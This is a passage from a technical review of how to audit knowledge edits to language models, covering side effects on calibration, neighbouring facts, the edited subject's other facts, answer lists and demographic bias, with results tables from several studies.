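Editing might affect these decisions only by damaging the model in general. To test this, Anand applied noise at five strengths. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 37.25% and raised the AURC by 0.088. Gentle LoRA and MEMIT raised the AURC more, even though their MMLU scores were far better. But the noise also raised perplexity to 25.97, close to gentle LoRA's 28.96, so by that measure most of gentle LoRA's harm looks like general damage. An auditor who had followed the earlier steps would have noticed this damage anyway, because perplexity had already more than doubled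 after 100 edits.

MEMIT provides better evidence of hidden harm, because it raised perplexity by only 17%. Anand found that it compressed the log-odds much more than noise that lowered MMLU scores slightly further. For plain false claims, the ratio of the standard deviation after the change to that before was 0.37 lower with MEMIT than with noise (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45). MEMIT changed five layers, and applying the change to any one alone had almost no effect on the spread.

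The last control trained each edit towards another fact's new answer. With aggressive LoRA, 100 edits with these shuffled targets compressed the log-odds as much as 100 normal edits did, so Anand attributed that result to fine-tuning in general and excluded it from the main findings. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled targets had damaged the model so badly that the control was no longer informative. The published results include no shuffled control for gentle LoRA, so fine-tuning in general could also explain those results, though the harm to a user would be the same.

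The unchanged MMLU score is also imprecise. Every reported score is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong after editing, the confidence interval around a difference of zero would extend about 3 points each way. Expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and its accuracy, also barely changed, rising from 0.296 to 0.299.

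### Generality and the retrieval test

The AURC also rose with reworded questions, with test facts that shared no relation with the edits, and with zsRE, although only 66 zsRE facts passed the filter. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, applying the same 1,000 gentle LoRA edits in three different orders raised the AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. All three rises were more than ten times the largest rise from noise, so the direction is clear, but the size is uncertain because the largest was about three times the smallest. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and its results need independent replication.

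A forced choice between two answers may not predict what a model writes when it can answer freely. Anand therefore ran a retrieval test with open-ended answers. The document collection held a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each fact, plus 600 unrelated ones. A retriever chose three documents for each question, and every version of the model received the same three. Accuracy fell from 59.2% for the unedited model to 47.1% with gentle LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. These percentages are consistent with a test of 174 questions, in which case gentle LoRA would have answered 21 fewer correctly. Even if we treat the two totals as separate samples, the 95% interval for gentle LoRA's drop is 1.7 to 22.5 points.

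This is a harsh test, because all three competing documents came up for every question. Ordinary retrieval would produce fewer conflicts and probably smaller losses. Anand found that the rise in AURC correctly ranked five versions of the model, from two editors, by retrieval accuracy. But it does not distinguish gentle LoRA from MEMIT. Gentle LoRA had a slightly larger rise but answered about three more retrieval questions correctly.

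The log-odds measure also does not reliably identify which answers will go wrong. Its score for predicting failures on individual facts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for gentle LoRA but 0.51 for MEMIT. For MEMIT, the model's confidence before editing was a better predictor, at 0.60. An auditor should therefore use the measure to compare versions of a model, and run a retrieval test with the documents users will actually have.

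### Published settings that destroyed the model

Three of the five model-editor combinations that Anand ran with published settings fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal, so a paper reporting only those two scores would have presented all three as working.

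To save time, Anand estimated the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of the published 100,000. Both methods use these statistics to protect existing knowledge, so the smaller sample may have contributed to the collapses. Suresh and Hariharan, by contrast, found AlphaEdit stable for 3,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's result also depended heavily on the order and batch size of the edits, which papers rarely vary. Applying the same edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.75%. Batches of 50 edits gave 22.75%, and batches of 200 gave 57.5%. After only 100 edits, all of these runs had scored about the same as the unedited model. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a configuration is safe, and an auditor should repeat a long sequence in several orders.

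### Robustness to unfamiliar inputs

A model can also keep its accuracy on ordinary test questions but do worse under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those questions. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied this in image models in *Edit at your own risk*. In one experiment, they edited classifiers to recognise vehicles on snow, then tested them on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures of both the edited subject and everything else the models could classify.

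Every editing method reduced accuracy on the corrupted pictures, but how much depended on the method and the layer. A low-rank update based on the same theory as ROME reduced it less than fine-tuning the layer by gradient descent. In CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, fine-tuning one layer preserved sometimes more and sometimes less accuracy than fine-tuning the whole model. Moving the weights only part of the way toward their new values made the drop in accuracy smaller but also reduced edit success somewhat.

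The evidence that editing specifically harms robustness is weaker than these results suggest. For images unrelated to the edit, Brown and colleagues measured robustness as the change in accuracy on corrupted images, without subtracting any loss of accuracy on clean ones. A model that had become worse at everything would score just as badly. They also did not test language models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

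An auditor can run a similar test on text by asking the same questions with and without spelling mistakes, before and after the edit. If the edit lowers accuracy by 2 points on clean questions and 7 points on misspelt ones, the 5-point difference measures the loss of robustness.

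## Checking facts about other entities

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test entities that share both the relation and the old object of the edited fact. If an edit that places the Louvre in Rome also makes the model place the Eiffel Tower there, an auditor can't tell whether the shared relation or the shared object led to the error. The prompts also miss entities linked to the edit in other ways. An edit can plausibly affect another entity through a shared relation, a shared object or a shared name, and each link needs its own test questions.

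### Building test questions for each route

If a model edited to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome also places the Prado in Rome, the edit probably spread through the shared relation, since the Prado was never in Paris. To test for this, the auditor keeps the relation and picks subjects whose true object is neither the old one nor the new one, such as the Prado (Madrid), the British Museum (London) and the Hermitage (Saint Petersburg).

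To test facts that share an object with the edit, the auditor keeps Paris or Rome and changes the relation. If the model names Rome as the capital of France, it has made an error about the old object, Paris. If it no longer places Rome on the Tiber, it has made an error about the new object, Rome. Questions whose correct answer is "Rome" are less useful because a model that overuses the word will do better on them. The prompt "A famous museum in Rome is" won't work because the edit makes the Louvre a correct answer.

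To test shared names, the auditor picks entities whose names contain a word from the edited subject's name. The Louvre Abu Dhabi is a separate museum in the United Arab Emirates, but the edited model might place it in Italy. The auditor asks for the country because the museum's name already contains the city. There is reason to expect this mistake because each token receives information only from earlier ones. "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre Abu Dhabi is in" therefore produce the same key at "Louvre", and the edited layer returns the same new value for both. The words that follow may or may not correct the mistake.

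An edit should change some facts about other entities, so the auditor has to remove those facts from the check first. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) identifies them with hand-made lists of dependent relations. For example, changing a person's mother can change who their siblings, aunts and uncles are. Li, Arous and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*, argued that earlier tests covered rewordings and irrelevant facts but neglected the logical implications of an edit. Huang and colleagues sort the facts neighbouring each edit into those that should change and those that should not, then make only the target edit and score both groups.

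The remaining questions need a comparison, because almost any edit changes a few answers. One option is to make an unrelated edit to a fresh copy of the model, such as moving Gazi University to Glasgow, and ask the same questions. In an invented example, the Louvre edit changes 24 of 300 answers and the Gazi edit changes 9, with 4 answers changing both times. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.2 points from the paired formula for benchmark scores, so the Louvre edit probably has an effect of its own on these facts.

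### Questions asked after a mention of the edited subject

Each of these questions is worth asking twice, once alone and once after a sentence about the Louvre. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used CounterFact+ to show that such a sentence makes errors much more common. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models and looked for the cause.

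They took 1,683 facts in equal parts from CounterFact and a similar dataset about popular Wikipedia entities, and made one edit at a time. Their main test for other entities used prompts like those in CounterFact+, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". They used GPT-4 to filter out test subjects related to the edited one.

The first three score columns below show the model's accuracy on these prompts, measured by Neighbourhood Score. SADR is a repair that the same researchers proposed.

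| Model and editor | Unedited | Edited | Edited with SADR | Paraphrase success | Paraphrase success with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 62.0% | 38.0% | 47.4% | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 64.3% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 64.3% | 30.6% | 45.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME | 58.3% | 8.8% | 35.0% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
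| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 58.3% | 16.2% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 89.2% |

On ordinary neighbourhood prompts, all six edited models stayed within 8 points of the unedited ones. When the edited subject was mentioned first, the drop ranged from 12 to 50 points. ROME did more damage than MEMIT on GPT-J but much less on Llama-3-8B, so a ranking of editors from one model may not hold for another. The sample of facts does not seem unusual, since ROME edits to GPT-J gave almost the same result on all 21,919 CounterFact records, a drop from 62.7% to 29.4%.

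After ROME edits, GPT-J went wrong because it gave the edited object a higher probability than the correct one, on average 24.9% compared with 10.5%. The correct object had kept most of its probability, which averaged 13.8% in the unedited model.

Wang and colleagues also put the edit statement before questions from PIQA, the test of physical common sense, which have nothing to do with the edited entity. Most scores changed little, although they concluded that the damage extends to unrelated tasks. On GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, scores stayed within about one point of the unedited model's. The clear exception was GPT-NeoX-20B edited with PMET, whose accuracy fell from 76.5% to 64.7%. Without the edit statement, the same edits lowered accuracy by only about one point.

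### Too much attention to the subject's last token

The attention part of each layer contains several heads. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. Wang and colleagues found that after an edit, some heads give too much weight to the last token of the edited subject. They called this attention drift. Their evidence comes from ROME edits to GPT-J and has three parts.

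They first copied internal outputs from the edited model into the original one, six layers at a time, to see which reproduced the error. The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 points in this test. Copying feed-forward outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as expected, since ROME edits a feed-forward layer. But copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers at the prompt's last token also lowered it, by up to 3.74 points. The error therefore seems to reach the answer through attention.

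Next, they measured how far attention at the prompt's last token had changed and compared this with the probability of the wrong answer:

| Measure of change | Correlation with the wrong answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Attention to the subject's last token, most affected head in each layer | 0.55 |
| Attention to all other tokens, most affected head in each layer | 0.49 |
| Attention to the subject's last token, all heads added together | 0.43 |
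| Size of the edited internal state | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation, so attention drift is a useful but incomplete predictor. It predicts only slightly better than attention to other tokens. The two measures are bound to overlap, because the attention weights in a head add up to 1 and any extra weight on the subject must come from other tokens.

The third test provides the strongest evidence because it was an intervention. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the original model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54%, and that of the correct answer rose by 28.6%, both in relative terms. Restoring only the weight on the subject's last token worked nearly as well. Attention to that token is therefore a cause of the errors, but not the only one, since almost half of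 the wrong answer's probability remained.

ROME's search for a new value may encourage this drift. The search rewards any vector that makes the model predict the new object, and a vector can easily do this by attracting more attention. To test this, Wang and colleagues made 100 edits to GPT-2-XL while preventing the search from using changes in attention weights. About half of the facts still reached a probability of at least 95%. For these easier facts, accuracy after a mention of the subject rose from 16.0% to 40.3%, compared with 56.0% before editing. For the harder facts, it rose from 9.0% to 37.7%, but edit success fell from 98.4% to 71.4%, so some edits seem to need the extra attention to work.

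### The repair and its cost

SADR (selective attention drift restriction) adds a penalty to the search for the new value, which works as follows.

1. For each layer, the method records the highest weight that any head in the original model gives to the subject's last token.
2. During the search, it looks for heads that exceed this limit.
3. It penalises those heads according to how far their attention has moved from the original pattern, measured by KL divergence.

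The penalty leaves other heads free to change. When Wang and colleagues restrained every head instead, both edit success and locality were worse.

SADR raised accuracy after a mention of the subject in all six rows of the main table, but never back to the unedited level. For GPT-NeoX-20B with MEMIT, the gain was barely 2 points, and edit success fell by 2.5 points. Edit success fell by less than 0.2 points in the other five rows. Paraphrase success fell by 1 to 3 points across all six.

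These success rates understate how much SADR weakens the edits, because they measure only whether the new object is more probable than the old one. Adding SADR to ROME lowered the average probability of the new object on paraphrased prompts from 76.9% to 53.7% on GPT-J and from 64.1% to 47.0% on Llama-3-8B. A user who asks about the fact in different words would therefore get the new answer less reliably. SADR also raised the time per edit on GPT-J from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds, which matters little for a handful of edits.

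The problem also affects editing methods outside the ROME family. On GPT-J, accuracy after a mention of the edited subject was 5.9% with WISE and 5.4% with MEND, and adding an attention penalty raised these to only 12.7% and 7.4%. MEND's score fell to 11.8% even on ordinary neighbourhood prompts, so most of its damage occurred without a mention of the subject.

### Searching thousands of facts

By checking a large sample of facts for changes, an auditor can find unexpected damage that hand-written test questions would miss. In *The Missing Piece in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) took about 10,000 connected facts from Wikidata5m, a knowledge graph with over 4.5 million entities. They used GPT-4 to turn each fact into prompts, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on every fact before and after editing.

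They expected an edit to do the most harm to facts close to it in the graph, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two facts. These are the average changes in perplexity when the edited facts were near one another in the graph. "Fine-tuning" here means training one layer without a cap on the weight change.

| Editor and number of edits | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | No connection |
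|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 edit | +5.8 | +9.4 | +9.5 | +10.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 edits | +11.9 | +11.9 | +11.4 | +5.4 |
| MEMIT, 1 edit | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −4.1 |
| MEMIT, 200 edits | −0.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +2.6 |

A fact's distance from the edit did not reliably predict damage. Unconnected facts were damaged most after one fine-tuning edit but least after ten. MEMIT's changes were small and also showed no steady pattern. The last column is probably noisy, because few facts in a connected sample will lack a path to the edit. The nearby groups may also include facts that should change. Even so, an auditor who tests only close neighbours in a knowledge graph could miss much of the damage.

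To build a better graph, the researchers marked a fact as an outlier if its change exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations. They linked each edited fact to its outliers and repeated this for 100 rounds of MEMIT edits, producing a new graph with about 10,000 links. After 200 MEMIT edits, perplexity rose by 1.2 for facts one step from an edit in the new graph and fell by 0.8 for facts with no connection. After ten edits, however, there was no clear pattern. The researchers built the graph using one editor and one model, so it may not apply to others.

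The share of facts that are outliers doesn't measure the share that the edit damaged. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of facts would be outliers however small the changes were, and the share can't exceed 20% under any distribution. To estimate the share of damaged facts, an auditor should count the facts that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards, and compare this with the same count for an unrelated edit.

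*The Missing Piece in Model Editing* also proposes repairing the worst outliers by using MEMIT to write back their original answers. Rewriting five facts lowered average perplexity, but rewriting ten raised it slightly again, presumably because each rewrite is itself an edit with side effects.

### A comparison with unlearning

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 13 newer and larger models, with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, a method from unlearning research, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. They adapted ReLearn to teach the new fact, so both methods had the same task. They used GPT-4o to generate hierarchies of facts in biology, economics, history and physics, from broad concepts such as the DNA double helix to details such as the year of its discovery.

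GPT-4o also graded the models' open-ended answers, and flagged unintended changes to related facts at a rate of 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning. But unlearning was also less effective at changing the target facts, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker update. It is also unclear what the percentages are measured against. The six failure rates for editing add up to 130%, so some answers must count under more than one category.

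*KnowledgeSmith* is inconsistent about where editing causes the worst unintended spread, placing it at the broad concepts in its introduction but at the lower levels in its results section. The study measures spread with questions that combine several facts, and some of those answers should change after an edit. Luo and colleagues tested knowledge of unrelated subjects with MMLU and found that editing was less stable than unlearning, especially in mid-sized models. This finding supports testing distant facts but doesn't identify which entities are at risk.

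### Evidence on shared names

None of these searches groups its results by shared words in names, so they don't measure how often edits spread by that route. The available examples are anecdotes. *The Missing Piece in Model Editing* describes an edit that changed Ethiopia's membership from the United Nations to the European Union. Afterwards, GPT-2-XL no longer described Michael Bloomberg as left-handed, and a sentence about Turkey's borders turned into a remark that the country is not part of the EU. The researchers picked these cases from the ten facts that changed most. The Turkey sentence fits the shared-object route, but neither Turkey nor Bloomberg shares a word with Ethiopia, so an edit can affect another entity even when their names have no words in common.

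Attention drift is an indirect reason to suspect that shared names matter. "Louvre Abu Dhabi" contains "Louvre", the token that attracted too much attention in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a question about Louvre Abu Dhabi could trigger the error without a separate sentence about the Louvre. In their tests, though, the token always referred to the edited subject.

A direct test would compare entities that share a word with the edited subject against similar entities that don't. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's birthplace from Brooklyn to Toronto, the auditor could compare the film director Neil Jordan, who shares his surname, with Jim Sheridan, another Irish director. To test the first name, the auditor could compare the actors Michael Caine and Roger Moore, both born in London. ROME and MEMIT tie the new value to the last token of the subject, here "Jordan", so Neil Jordan's birthplace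 should be more likely to change than Michael Caine's. One changed birthplace would only be anecdotal evidence, so the auditor would need to repeat this over many edits, using only people whose birthplaces the unedited model gives correctly.

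## Checking the edited subject's other facts

An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome is more likely to damage other facts about the Louvre than facts about other museums. ROME and MEMIT attach the new value to the subject's key, which is nearly the same in every question about the Louvre. The prompt "The Louvre opened in the year" therefore receives all of the change, while a question about the Prado receives a fraction of it. This means the new value has to encode the new location and everything else the old value encoded. ROME's only safeguard for these other facts is a penalty that keeps the model's continuation of "Louvre is a" close to the original. The penalty helps the model keep treating the Louvre as a museum, but it does little to preserve the opening year.

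### Choosing facts that should stay the same

*UniEdit* (2025), an editing benchmark, defines "subject specificity" as giving the same answer before and after the edit for every relation except the edited one. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the Louvre's country should become Italy. An auditor can build a fairer list in four steps:

1. List the subject's facts from a knowledge base such as Wikidata.
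2. Remove any fact that someone who accepted the new location would have to revise, such as the country or the nearest river. Remove doubtful cases too, such as the language of the signs.
3. Keep only the facts that the unedited model answers correctly.
4. Include some facts whose answers are of the same type as the new object. If the edit changes a person's birthplace to Toronto, the place of death is a good test, because "Toronto" is a plausible wrong answer there. The model is unlikely to give "Toronto" as a birth year.

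After an edit to a person's gender or citizenship, the list should also include occupation, where errors can reveal demographic bias.

### How many other answers change

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested 804 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, one at a time. For each subject, they picked an unrelated Wikidata relation at random, and GPT-4 turned it into a question. For example, one edit changed Grant Hill from a basketball player to a footballer, and the question asked which country he represents. The score is how often the edited model agrees with the original model. The last column gives the study's locality scores on CounterFact's usual questions about other subjects. T-Patcher is an editor that adds a few neurons to the last layer for each edit.

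| Editor | Edited subject's other facts | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| T-Patcher | 91.5% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| IKE | 84.1% | 35.6% |
| ROME | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| MEND | 73.5% | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 12.9% | 1.0% |

ROME changed roughly a fifth of the answers about the edited subject's other facts, so Yao and colleagues overstated its precision when they concluded that editors change only the target attribute. ROME, MEMIT and MEND all did 10 to 20 points worse on these facts than on other subjects, as we would expect if an edit is most likely to disturb facts about the same subject. The comparison is rough, because the two tests use different kinds of prompt. IKE did worse on other subjects, probably because the new fact in its prompt interferes most when the next question is about the same relation.

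The study labels its fine-tuning row FT-L, but the appendix describes training without a cap, so the 12.9% does not apply to constrained fine-tuning. Some of the test questions are also easy. For example, one question after an edit to Gleb Kotelnikov's native language is about his gender, which has two likely answers and which his first name suggests.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which introduces an editor that changes only a few neurons, gives an example of such errors. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT answered unrelated prompts with "Czech Republic" and "Salzburg", while the new editor preserved a birth date and birthplace. This is a single case that the editor's developers chose.

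### The round-trip test

Many questions about a subject have several correct answers, such as which books a novelist has written. If an edit replaces one of the books with a false title, nobody can say exactly how probable the others should be afterwards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by making a second edit that restores the original answer. The model should then behave as it did before the first edit, so any remaining difference is a side effect.

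One test case concerns James J. Lovelace, who attended five institutions. The first edit replaces the United States Army Command and General Staff College with the Cranbrook Educational Community, and the second edit puts the staff college back. The test then measures how the two edits have affected the model's knowledge of the other four institutions.

Let p(o) be the probability of a correct answer o before the two edits, and p′(o) its probability afterwards. The test has three scores:

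- Distortion is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, after scaling each set to add up to 1. With m as the average of the scaled p and p′, D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(p′‖m).
- Ignore rate is the share of the other correct answers for which p(o) > p′(o). It leaves out the answer that the second edit restored.
- Failure rate is the share of test cases with an ignore rate above 0.5.

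In this invented example, a novelist has four known works, and the round trip replaces and then restores *Harbour*.

| Title | Before | After | Before, scaled | After, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harbour* | 0.20 | 0.720 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| *Winter Road* | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| *The Clerk* | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| *Salt* | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

All three of the other titles have lost probability, so the ignore rate is 3/3 = 1 and the case counts as a failure. The distortion is about 0.149 with natural logarithms. The edit would still pass an ordinary edit-success test, because *Harbour* is again the most likely answer, but the model will now almost always name *Harbour* when a reader asks for one of the novelist's books.

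Li and colleagues ran 5,000 round trips on each of two models. In the easy half, the restored answer is close in meaning to the other correct answers, and in the hard half it is far from them. Each cell below gives the easy result first, then the hard one. The distortion values are presumably multiplied by 100, since the divergence cannot exceed 1. Fine-tuning again has no cap.

| Model and editor | Edit success (%) | Distortion | Ignore rate (%) | Failure rate (%) |
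|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, fine-tuning | 89.5 / 90.1 | 6.5 / 11.4 | 74.5 / 80.8 | 72.2 / 80.8 |
| GPT-2-XL, MEND | 78.2 / 80.5 | 6.5 / 9.7 | 87.9 / 90.6 | 86.9 / 89.4 |
| GPT-2-XL, ROME | 99.8 / 99.9 | 7.8 / 14.9 | 67.4 / 74.4 | 64.6 / 73.7 |
| GPT-2-XL, MEMIT | 86.4 / 88.1 | 5.9 / 10.3 | 50.0 / 53.4 | 45.4 / 50.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 / 100.0 | 9.6 / 16.1 | 96.4 / 97.5 | 96.6 / 97.3 |
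| GPT-J, MEND | 99.4 / 99.1 | 8.6 / 14.4 | 91.0 / 87.6 | 90.7 / 86.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.7 / 99.8 | 6.9 / 14.0 | 67.4 / 79.0 | 65.6 / 77.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.5 / 99.7 | 6.4 / 13.5 | 56.9 / 72.0 | 53.5 / 70.4 |

MEMIT does the least harm and ROME the second least on both models when measured by ignore rate, but ROME is the worst of the four methods on GPT-2-XL when measured by distortion. The two scores can rank methods differently because the ignore rate counts a tiny fall in probability the same as a fall to zero. About half of the probabilities would fall if they moved at random, so MEMIT's 50% on GPT-2-XL is weak evidence of damage. MEMIT's edits also failed more often on GPT-2-XL than on GPT-J, where its ignore rates were higher.

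Distortion has a different weakness. It can rise because an editor pushes the restored answer far above its original probability, even if the other answers become no less likely. To supplement both scores, an auditor can ask the model to list all of the novelist's books before and after the round trip, then count the correct titles in each list.

### Restoring several answers at once

Li and colleagues proposed a repair called multi-label editing, which uses MEMIT to write three correct answers in the same update instead of one. It brought the ignore rate below 5% and the failure rate below 2% in every test, but lowered edit success:

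| Model and test half | MEMIT | MEMIT with multi-label editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, easy | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-2-XL, hard | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-J, easy | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-J, hard | 99.7% | 80.3% |

The low ignore rates are less impressive than they look, because the repair raises the probability of some of the answers that the test checks. If an auditor runs the repair on three of a novelist's four books, the result for the fourth is the most informative. The method also requires someone to compile a list of correct answers for each edit.

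### Adding an answer to a list

Some updates should add an answer without replacing any. When a country hosts the Winter Olympics for the first time, the earlier hosts remain correct. Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,962 invented additions and 993 real ones. Each question came with about ten correct answers and two lists of false ones, a "hard" list of things directly connected to the new answer and a "random" list of unrelated things. The researchers removed answers until the unedited model gave every correct one a higher probability than every false one.

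Their forgetting score combines the ranking of the correct answers with their total probability:

Forgetting = 1 − (1 − R) × min(1, C)

R is the share of the old correct answers that are now less probable than the most probable false answer, with slightly more weight on the more probable correct answers. C is the total probability of the old correct answers after the edit, divided by their total probability before it. Suppose an edit adds a fifth book to the novelist's list. If one of the four old titles becomes less probable than a false title, and the four together lose half their probability, then R is about 0.25 and C is 0.5, so the score is about 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

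The noise score applies the same idea to false answers:

Noise = 1 − (1 − S) × min(1, 1/G)

S is the share of false answers that are now more probable than the least likely correct answer, and G is the factor by which the false answers' total probability has grown. The noise score can exaggerate the problem. If the false answers' total probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, G is 10 and the noise score is at least 90%, although a user would rarely see any of these answers.

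To reduce the damage, Ma and colleagues proposed APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), which adds three penalties to an editor's search. The first keeps a margin between the probabilities of correct and false answers, the second discourages drops in the probabilities of correct answers, and the third discourages rises in those of false answers. The table shows results for invented additions to Llama-2-7B, scored against the hard list. Each cell gives the percentage without APP and then with it.

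| Editor | Forgetting | Noise | Edit success | Paraphrase success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 → 68.4 | 60.6 → 49.6 | 98.3 → 98.0 | 87.7 → 85.2 |
| MEND | 35.4 → 32.6 | 33.5 → 29.7 | 95.2 → 92.9 | 86.0 → 82.5 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 → 38.8 | 84.1 → 17.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 99.1 → 96.5 |
| ROME | 93.1 → 43.1 | 82.5 → 20.1 | 99.7 → 100.0 | 97.7 → 94.2 |

Among the editors tested without APP, ROME and MEMIT had the worst forgetting scores but the best locality scores, at 94.4% and 92.1%. MEND caused the least forgetting but had a locality score of only 47.5%. Anyone choosing an editor by the standard locality test would therefore have picked one of the two that most damaged the list.

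APP lowered edit success only slightly on Llama-2-7B, but the success test is easy to pass because the new answer only has to be more probable than the least likely of the old ones. The drop was larger on GPT-2-XL, where ROME's edit success fell from 99.3% to 96.2% with APP and its paraphrase success fell from 94.1% to 87.2%.

APP also uses the correct answers during editing, which gives it an advantage over the ordinary editors. Ma and colleagues controlled for this by giving ROME and MEMIT all the correct answers as editing targets. Forgetting fell to 50.3% for ROME and 48.1% for MEMIT, so most of APP's reduction in forgetting comes from using those answers. Noise stayed at about 65% for both, far above APP's results, so APP's main contribution is reducing false answers. It also reduced noise on the random list, which it had not used during editing.

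Damage was smaller for real additions than for invented ones. ROME's forgetting score on GPT-2-XL was 57.7% for real additions and 87.4% for invented ones, although the two sets cover different relations. The labels also need checking. In the published example about the Winter Olympics, the list of false hosts includes Japan and Russia, which have both hosted the Games. An edited model that gives them more probability would get a worse noise score even though those answers are correct.

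### Several edits to one subject

When someone edits a second fact about the same subject, the first edit becomes one of the subject's other facts, which the second edit should preserve. Li and colleagues tested a version of this with linked pairs of edits. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. They measured how much the second edit lowered the probability of *Hamlet* as a notable work of Shakespeare, a fact that is not part of either edit. On GPT-J, this probability fell by an average of 90% with fine-tuning, 81% with ROME, 65% with MEMIT and 43% with MEND.

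For ROME and MEMIT, these falls are much larger than the share of answers that changed in Yao and colleagues' test, partly because an answer's probability can drop a long way before another answer becomes more likely. The falls may also overstate the damage, because some may be consistent with the edits. For example, if *Hamlet* is in French and Shakespeare wrote in German, one consistent conclusion is that Shakespeare did not write the play.

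Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, studied unlinked facts about the same subject, such as a basketball player's team and citizenship. CounterFact averages 1.1 edits per subject, so they built a dataset that averages 4.9. They first used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Edit success and paraphrase success fell as the number of edits per subject rose, but the Neighbourhood Score and perplexity did not change, so those two standard checks would have missed the problem.

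Duan and colleagues then compared six editors on GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN were barely affected, but their edits were weaker to begin with. To find out which edits suffered, they tested sequences in which the first and last edits either shared a subject or did not. The first edit scored much lower when the last one concerned the same subject, so later edits were overwriting earlier ones.

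This happens because the facts share a key. In a test with two MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. A matrix can return only one value for one key, so the second edit replaces or distorts the value that the first one wrote. Batch editing had the same problem because the method has to fit two different values to one key. Duan and colleagues did not propose a fix.

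Researchers have since found the same weakness in newer models. *EAMET* (2025) made 10,000 zsRE edits at once to Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured edit success on subjects with more than one edited fact. As the number of edited facts per subject rose, success declined for existing editors but stayed stable for the paper's new editor, also called EAMET. The test did not check whether the subjects' unedited facts survived.

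MEMIT-Merge, another repair, searches for a single value that satisfies all the new facts about a subject. According to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), this resolves the conflict when the test prompt has the same form as the editing prompt. But a model that correctly completes "The headquarters of Apple is in" may fail when a user requests the same fact with a question or an instruction. The paper proposes an editor, RoSE, to fix this. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists several edits to one subject as an unsolved problem, especially in long texts. After each new edit, an auditor should therefore retest every earlier edit to that subject as a statement, a question and an instruction.

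## Checking for demographic bias after edits about people

An average can hide damage to one group of people, so a check for demographic bias splits the results by group. It also tests whether the new errors follow stereotypes. For example, a model edited to describe a physicist as a woman might then say that she works in nursing.

### Seesaw-CF

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, built a dataset for this purpose called Seesaw-CF. It contains 3,516 edits, each of which changes a person's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language. There are three kinds of test:

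- Other people (2,108 edits). For each edit, Wikidata supplies up to 100 men and 100 women for whom the new object is true. If the edit changes the engineer Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's mother tongue from Dutch to English, one prompt is "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is".
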